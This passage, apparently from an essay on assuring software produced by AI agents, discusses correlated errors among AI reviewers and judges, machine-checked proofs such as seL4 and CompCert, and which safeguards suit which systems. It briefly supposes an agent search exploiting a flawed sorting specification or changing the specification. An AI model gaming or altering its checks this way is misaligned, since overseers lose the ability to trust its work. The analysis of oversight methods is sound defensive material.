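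Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore helps less than one might hope. After allowing for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. They also found that a model judging other models overrates weaker ones, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Anthropic uses a model as a judge in this way when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

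Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

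Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. By the same measure, the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people also share mistakes, though less than the models did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions with a legal answer. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

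An assessor can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting known faults. Suppose she plants 200 and each reviewer misses 20. If their misses are independent, about two faults should escape both. If nine escape both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.39. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the test could make the reviewers look better than they are.

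A second check of a different kind is usually better than another similar reviewer, because a reference program, a test hidden from the search or a measurement in real use is less likely to share a model's misconceptions. However, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

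### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A mathematical proof can sometimes replace both reviewers and a service record. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The proof shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, including inputs that nobody has tried. A program called a proof checker verifies every step. As long as the checker works, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

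A sound proof checker also makes it safer to search through many candidates. Unlike an ordinary test, it accepts no program that violates the specification, so it gives the same protection however many candidates the agent tries.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and holds only if the compiler and hardware are correct. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested many compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs. They found some in CompCert, but no wrong translations by the parts the proof covered.

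Until recently, few companies could afford so much work. AI agents could make proofs much cheaper, and the checker will catch their false steps. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but on only 44% in a system for Rust and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. These problems were far smaller than an operating system. Models have improved since, so the success rates are probably out of date.

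### Where proof stops helping

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Suppose a company specifies that a sorting program must return a list in the right order but forgets to require that the list contain all the original items. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification, and a search for the fastest program would probably find it. People therefore have to understand the specification, and the agent must not be able to change it. Auditors could do a comprehension audit of the specification even if nobody could explain the code.

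Writing a specification also forces people to decide what they want. Trail of Bits describes asking three leading models to translate a tiny function from C into Python. The function adds one to a whole number. All three models gave the same translation, and none mentioned that the two versions can behave differently when the result is too large for the C version to store. Nobody can prove the translation correct without first deciding what should happen in that case. For the bank, a proof could show that the payments program follows its holiday table on every date, but not that the table lists the right holidays.

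Like legacy software, a trained model is a program whose calculations are exactly defined. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small networks, such as that slight changes to a particular image cannot change the network's label for it. But to prove that a language model behaves well in general, they would need a specification of good behaviour for any text a user might type, and nobody knows how to write one. Even with one, they would have to reason about billions of weights that training has not arranged into parts with separate purposes.

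Proofs about the ordinary software around a model can still protect people from some of the model's mistakes. For example, a small program could block every payment that a person hasn't approved. A proof that this program always works would hold no matter how the model behaved, although a person could still approve a bad payment.

### Which safeguards suit which system

The ratings below assume that the owners apply each safeguard competently. "Works in part" means that the safeguard does not cover an important kind of failure.

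| Safeguard | Payments program | Kernel | Successor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving it unchanged | Works in part: holidays and payment rules change | Works, if the company gives up further speed gains | Works in part: the weights can stay fixed, but users' requests change |
| Limiting what it can reach | Works in part: the bank can hold back unusual totals, but an ordinary-looking total may be wrong | Works in part: memory limits do not make its results correct | Works in part: users can still act on bad answers |
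| Running old and new side by side | Works, except for cases that only the new version should handle | Works, with the reference program as the comparison | Works in part: somebody must judge which answer is better |
| Keeping a version to return to | Works, if the old version can still read current payments | Works: the company can also use the reference program | Works in part: it cannot undo advice or code already in use |
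| Calling back the author | Works in part: some of the programmers may be dead or may have forgotten | Does not work: nobody knew why the code was fast, and the agent would have to investigate afresh | Works in part: the laboratory can rerun the agents if it kept their weights, logs and tools |
| Asking independent reviewers | Works in part: reviewers may share a misunderstanding | Works in part: AI reviewers may miss the same faults | Works in part: AI judges may accept mistakes they would make themselves |
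| Machine-checked proof | Works in part: someone must first reconstruct what the program should do | Works in part: memory limits are easier to prove than results with rounding errors | Does not work for its general behaviour, though it can cover software around it |
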